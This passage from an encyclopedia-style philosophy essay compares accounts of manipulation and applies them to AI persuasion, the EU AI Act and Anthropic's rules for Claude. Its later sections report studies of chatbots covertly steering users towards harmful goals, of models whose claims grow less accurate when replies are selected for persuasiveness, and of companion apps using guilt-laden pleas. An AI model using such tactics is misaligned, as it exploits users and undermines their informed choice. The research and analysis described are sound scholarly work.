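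Noggle's view avoids much of the breadth of Klenk's account, since a seller who leads nobody into a mistake has not manipulated anyone. Nor has the insincere politician, because accepting a sound argument is not a mistake. But it is doubtful that pressure always works through weakness of will, and the encyclopedia cites Cohen's criticism of this claim. A parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone may have sensibly judged that peace is worth the money. If that is not a mistake, Noggle has to say that the nagging was not manipulation, although nagging is a standard example of open manipulation.

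Klenk objects instead that an account based on the intention to trick people, or to induce mistakes in them, does not cover manipulation that lacks this intention. For example, a cafeteria manager who promotes salad wants people to eat salad and does not care whether they make a mistake along the way, and a recommender system may have no intentions at all.

In Noggle's 1996 version, what counts as a mistake depends on the influencer's own standards. Janice's father thought her guilt about the New York trip was appropriate, so by his standards he was not leading her into a mistake. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that such an account must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about what is ideal for the other person are valid, and must require the influencer to make some effort to see things from that person's side.

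Cohen denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation. He thinks the concept rests on the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. According to the encyclopedia's summary of his book, the metaphor fits an influence better the more of certain features it has. The influence may get into the target's head, exploit psychological vulnerabilities, have effects the target does not want, or depart from what people expect in the situation. The influencer may intend to operate the person like a mechanism. Lack of transparency is only one of several such features, most of which come in degrees.

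The colleague who tempted the recovering alcoholic hid nothing, but he exploited her addiction, did her serious harm and behaved as colleagues are not supposed to. On Cohen's account, he is therefore still close to a clear case of manipulation. The politician is further from one, because she hid her motive but exploited no weakness in her voters. Describing both cases by degree seems more natural than giving a simple yes or no. The disadvantage is that Cohen's account has no sharp boundary, so two people could agree on every fact about a borderline case and still disagree about whether it was manipulation.

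Cohen's work also challenges Klenk's starting point, that manipulation departs from an ideal of persuasion in which people influence each other by showing each other reasons. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often two aspects of the same thing. If so, it will often be hard to say whether someone chose a method for the reasons it reveals or for its other effects.

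Like Klenk in 2021, Cohen does not think manipulation is wrong in itself. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail. One of his examples is calming a person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. His article belongs to a debate with Noggle that the *Journal of Practical Ethics* scheduled for September 2026. In *Manipulation*, the editors, De Marco and Davies, announced that commentaries by four other authors would follow in March 2027.

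## Open persuasion by AI judged by both views, 2022 to 2026

A company that wants to be open about its chatbot has to decide what to disclose. In his 2024 article on generative AI, Klenk asks what has to stay hidden for an influence to count as manipulation on the hidden-influence view. It could be the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, or how the influence came about. On the last reading, every unlabelled AI-written message would be manipulative, however harmless. A label identifying a text as AI-made discloses only how the influence came about, not the company's aim or the means by which the text is supposed to work.

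In one of Klenk's examples, a health assistant looks through a user's recent purchases and writes, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The user knows that a program wrote this, can guess that the aim is a better diet, and will almost certainly notice the appeal to shame. But the user may not know that the program searched the purchase history or, if the company tested several wordings, why it chose this one.

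Disclosure may also change nothing. Klenk borrows Anne Barnhill's example of an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home. Buyers may know the trick and still find the house more appealing. If this is manipulation, as Klenk thinks, a notice about the cookies would not end it.

### Can transparency itself manipulate?

Hao Wang argued in 2022 that companies can manipulate people by being open about how their algorithms work. Wang's example is the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge whether someone is creditworthy. Anyone can find out what kinds of data go into the score and that paying bills on time improves it. According to Wang, people who learn this come to see the score's standards as natural and objective, and stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. They then make themselves into reliable borrowers, which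 is profitable for lenders.

Wang adopted Susser and colleagues' idea that manipulation exploits vulnerabilities, but not their requirement that it be hidden. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, thinks Wang's argument fails on those terms. He argues that people routinely treat shared norms as objective, often to their benefit, so doing so is hardly a vulnerability. If the credit system is unfair, he thinks the fault lies with the system, and he sees no evidence that secrecy would end it any sooner. Ulrik Franke had also pointed out, in a 2022 reply to Wang, that following such norms can be in the borrower's interest.

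Klenk nevertheless accepts Wang's conclusion for a different reason. In his view, whether a company manipulates users depends on why it chose one way of explaining its algorithm over another. A company that could publish either a text or a video is not manipulating anyone if it picks the video because people learn more from videos. But it is manipulating users if it picks the video to win their favour, even if it decided to be open for ethical reasons and the video happens to inform them well.

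The hidden-influence view can explain part of this. The scoring criteria may be public while the purpose of publicising them is hidden, and Susser and colleagues want people to understand the purpose too. The two views disagree if borrowers know that the lenders' explanations are meant to prevent criticism. Nothing is hidden in that case, but Klenk would still call the explanations manipulative if the lenders did not choose them to reveal reasons.

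In 2024 Franke raised the worry that protecting people from manipulative transparency could mean promoting what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty, which is living as one's "higher self" would choose. Officials who claim to know what people's higher selves want can use that claim to justify authoritarian rules. Klenk (2024) replies in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* that the indifference view sets a standard for how people influence each other and does not prescribe what anyone should believe or want.

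The standard requires more than accuracy. The output of a credit-rating algorithm does determine your credit rating, but this gives you no reason to do anything if you don't know what a credit rating is. Klenk adds that manipulative transparency may still be permissible, since a company can explain its algorithm well but for the wrong reasons. This partly answers Franke's worry, but it means that a regulator still has to decide separately whether to act.

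### Four ways to sell a tariff

An invented case shows where the two views differ. An energy company's chatbot, clearly labelled as AI, recommends a tariff that really would save the user €120 a year, and the user knows that the company wants the sale. The table applies each definition to four ways of making the recommendation.

| What the chatbot does | Hidden-influence view | Indifference view |
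|---|---|---|
| Shows the calculation so that the user sees the reason to switch | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Shows the same calculation only because, in tests, it sold the tariff to 12% of users, against 9% for a guilt appeal | Not manipulation, unless users must also know how the company chose the message | Manipulation |
| Uses the guilt appeal | Not manipulation, if the user recognises the appeal | Manipulation, unless the company chose it to show users a reason |
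| Silently lists the cheapest tariff first to make the saving easy to see | Manipulation, if users cannot easily notice the ordering | Not manipulation |

The guilt appeal might say that the user's children are going without because their parent is lazy. Susser and colleagues would probably treat this, like other blatant guilt trips, as persuasion by a bad reason. A company that had seen the test results would have little reason to use it, except on customers who respond more to guilt than to numbers. Those customers might not realise that the company had singled them out, in which case the appeal could also count as manipulation on the hidden-influence view.

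The ordered list resembles the cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, which Susser and colleagues think is plausibly manipulative. Under their stricter definition, the list may not be manipulative, because anyone who glances at the prices can see how the company sorted them. Under their looser definition, it is manipulative if users overlook the ordering. Klenk's verdict seems more natural. On his account, the list is not manipulative whether or not users notice the order, because the company chose that order to help them see a reason.

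The two calculations are the hardest to compare because the user sees the same words in both. To apply the indifference view, an investigator would need to know how the company trained the chatbot or selected its messages. Test records, internal instructions and the scoring rule used in training would help.

If the results had been the other way round, a company that wanted users to see the reason would have kept the calculation and given up three sales in every hundred conversations, while one that cared only about sales would have switched to guilt. This fits Klenk's suggestion that, when motives are mixed, the wish to reveal reasons should be strong enough to produce the same choice across a range of circumstances. The result of Klenk's original 2021 test is less certain here, as it was for the insincere politician.

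It still sounds odd to say that the company manipulated a customer by showing an accurate and relevant calculation. But the company gave the customer a good reason this month only because good reasons happened to increase sales, so the indifference view is more convincing as a judgement on the company's procedure than on that one conversation.

### Selecting replies for their effect

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them. In some conversations, the model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this increased the effect on opinions by 2.32 percentage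 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

Models persuaded people best when they supplied a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the information became less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations researchers expected to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

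The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become significantly more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended instead on how many claims a model made, and models that made more claims tended to get more wrong.

On the indifference view, all of the second model's selections were manipulative, because it scored replies only by their predicted effect on opinions. On the hidden-influence view, many of the inaccurate replies can also count as manipulative, since people who believe a false claim do not know what is wrong with the method used to influence them. The views differ over the accurate replies, which gave people true information only because it was predicted to change their opinions. The experiment cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows that selecting replies for their effect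 can produce what looks like reasoned argument while making the reasons worse.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect such a process from conversations alone. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had two people label the tactics and hidden incentives in 100 chatbot replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. A language model doing the same job agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers abandoned this approach and took the labels from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply. A test for indifference should be even harder to run on text alone, because motives leave fewer traces in a text than tactics do.

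### What disclosure does to persuasion

Susser and colleagues' argument from autonomy assumes that people regain some control once they know what is influencing them. Experiments suggest that whether they do depends on what they learn.

Knowing that AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest were not told who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although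 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views, and the word "expert" may have given the AI some authority. Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI instead of a human. But an argument can change people's views even if they judge it unpersuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in views.

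A notice about commercial influence may not be enough either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,012 participants, on whether AI models could steer shoppers towards sponsored products. Afterwards the researchers told participants that they had been studying manipulation by AI. Sales then fell by 5.0 percentage points among people who had seen an explicit disclosure while shopping, almost the same as among people who had seen none. Shoppers had apparently learned little they could use from the earlier disclosure.

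Blunter disclosures work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared an ordinary AI label with a card stating that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, reproduced its full instructions, and warned that the instructions forbade it to admit during the conversation that it was trying to persuade. Disclosing the persuasive intent reduced persuasion. Because participants learned the aim and much of the method together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

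Smith and colleagues disclosed even more. In their main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half saw notes alongside the conversation that named the chatbot's tactics, explained how they might influence the reader, and identified the hidden incentive. People's beliefs moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without the notes and 3.30 points with them, a 78% reduction.

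Some of this reduction may have come from the notes' explicit warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The result still supports the idea that concealment makes influence much more effective. It doesn't show that manipulation has to be concealed, because Smith and colleagues included covertness in their definition from the start. Klenk can also accept the finding, because the indifference view is not about how well manipulation works once people notice it.

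Research on companion apps provides some evidence of which visible tactics people consider manipulative. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a brief exchange in which a fictional app replied to a user's goodbye. Participants rated all five pressuring replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. The plea "I exist solely for you" also made them more inclined to stop using the app, averaging 70 on a 100-point scale, compared with 46 for the neutral reply. The teasing promise of "one more thing" did not make them more inclined to stop, although it had kept people talking longest in the earlier experiment.

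These ratings fit Klenk's claim that people recognise open manipulation. They are not decisive, because participants were asked specifically about emotional manipulation and had only read the exchange they were judging. The most important missing fact for the indifference view is how the real apps came to produce such replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether this happened through optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning.

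### The European and Anthropic rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour using either "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Only the subliminal techniques have to escape awareness, so the ban does not require influence to be hidden. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, expressly includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist.

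Its other conditions are demanding. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. None of the four tariff messages would meet these conditions, since the customer ends up €120 better off. A single plea from a companion app probably would not either, though a long series might if it seriously harmed an isolated user.

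The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban contain elements of both philosophical views. They accept that a system can be manipulative without anyone intending it, for instance by learning manipulative techniques from its training data. This is close to Klenk's functional version of the indifference view. But when the guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, they associate persuasion with transparency and describe manipulation as often covert. Article 50(1) of the Act separately requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but this disclosure need not include the system's aim or method.

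In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its AI model Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people through techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses" or otherwise bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong.

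This test does not require manipulation to be hidden either. A guilt trip that exploits a weakness breaks the rule even if the user sees through it. The remark about disclosure concerns concealment, but Anthropic offers it as a warning sign, not a definition, and it depends on what Claude would be willing to disclose, regardless of what the user knows.

If the energy company's chatbot ran on Claude, the guilt appeal would normally break Anthropic's rule, but the ordered list would not, because Claude could easily explain the order. The calculation chosen for the sales it produced would probably be allowed too, since the saving is accurate and relevant. The rule is more lenient here than the indifference view, under which the company's reason for choosing the calculation would be objectionable. But Claude would have had to refuse to use the guilt appeal even if it had sold better in the tests,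 whatever the company's motives.
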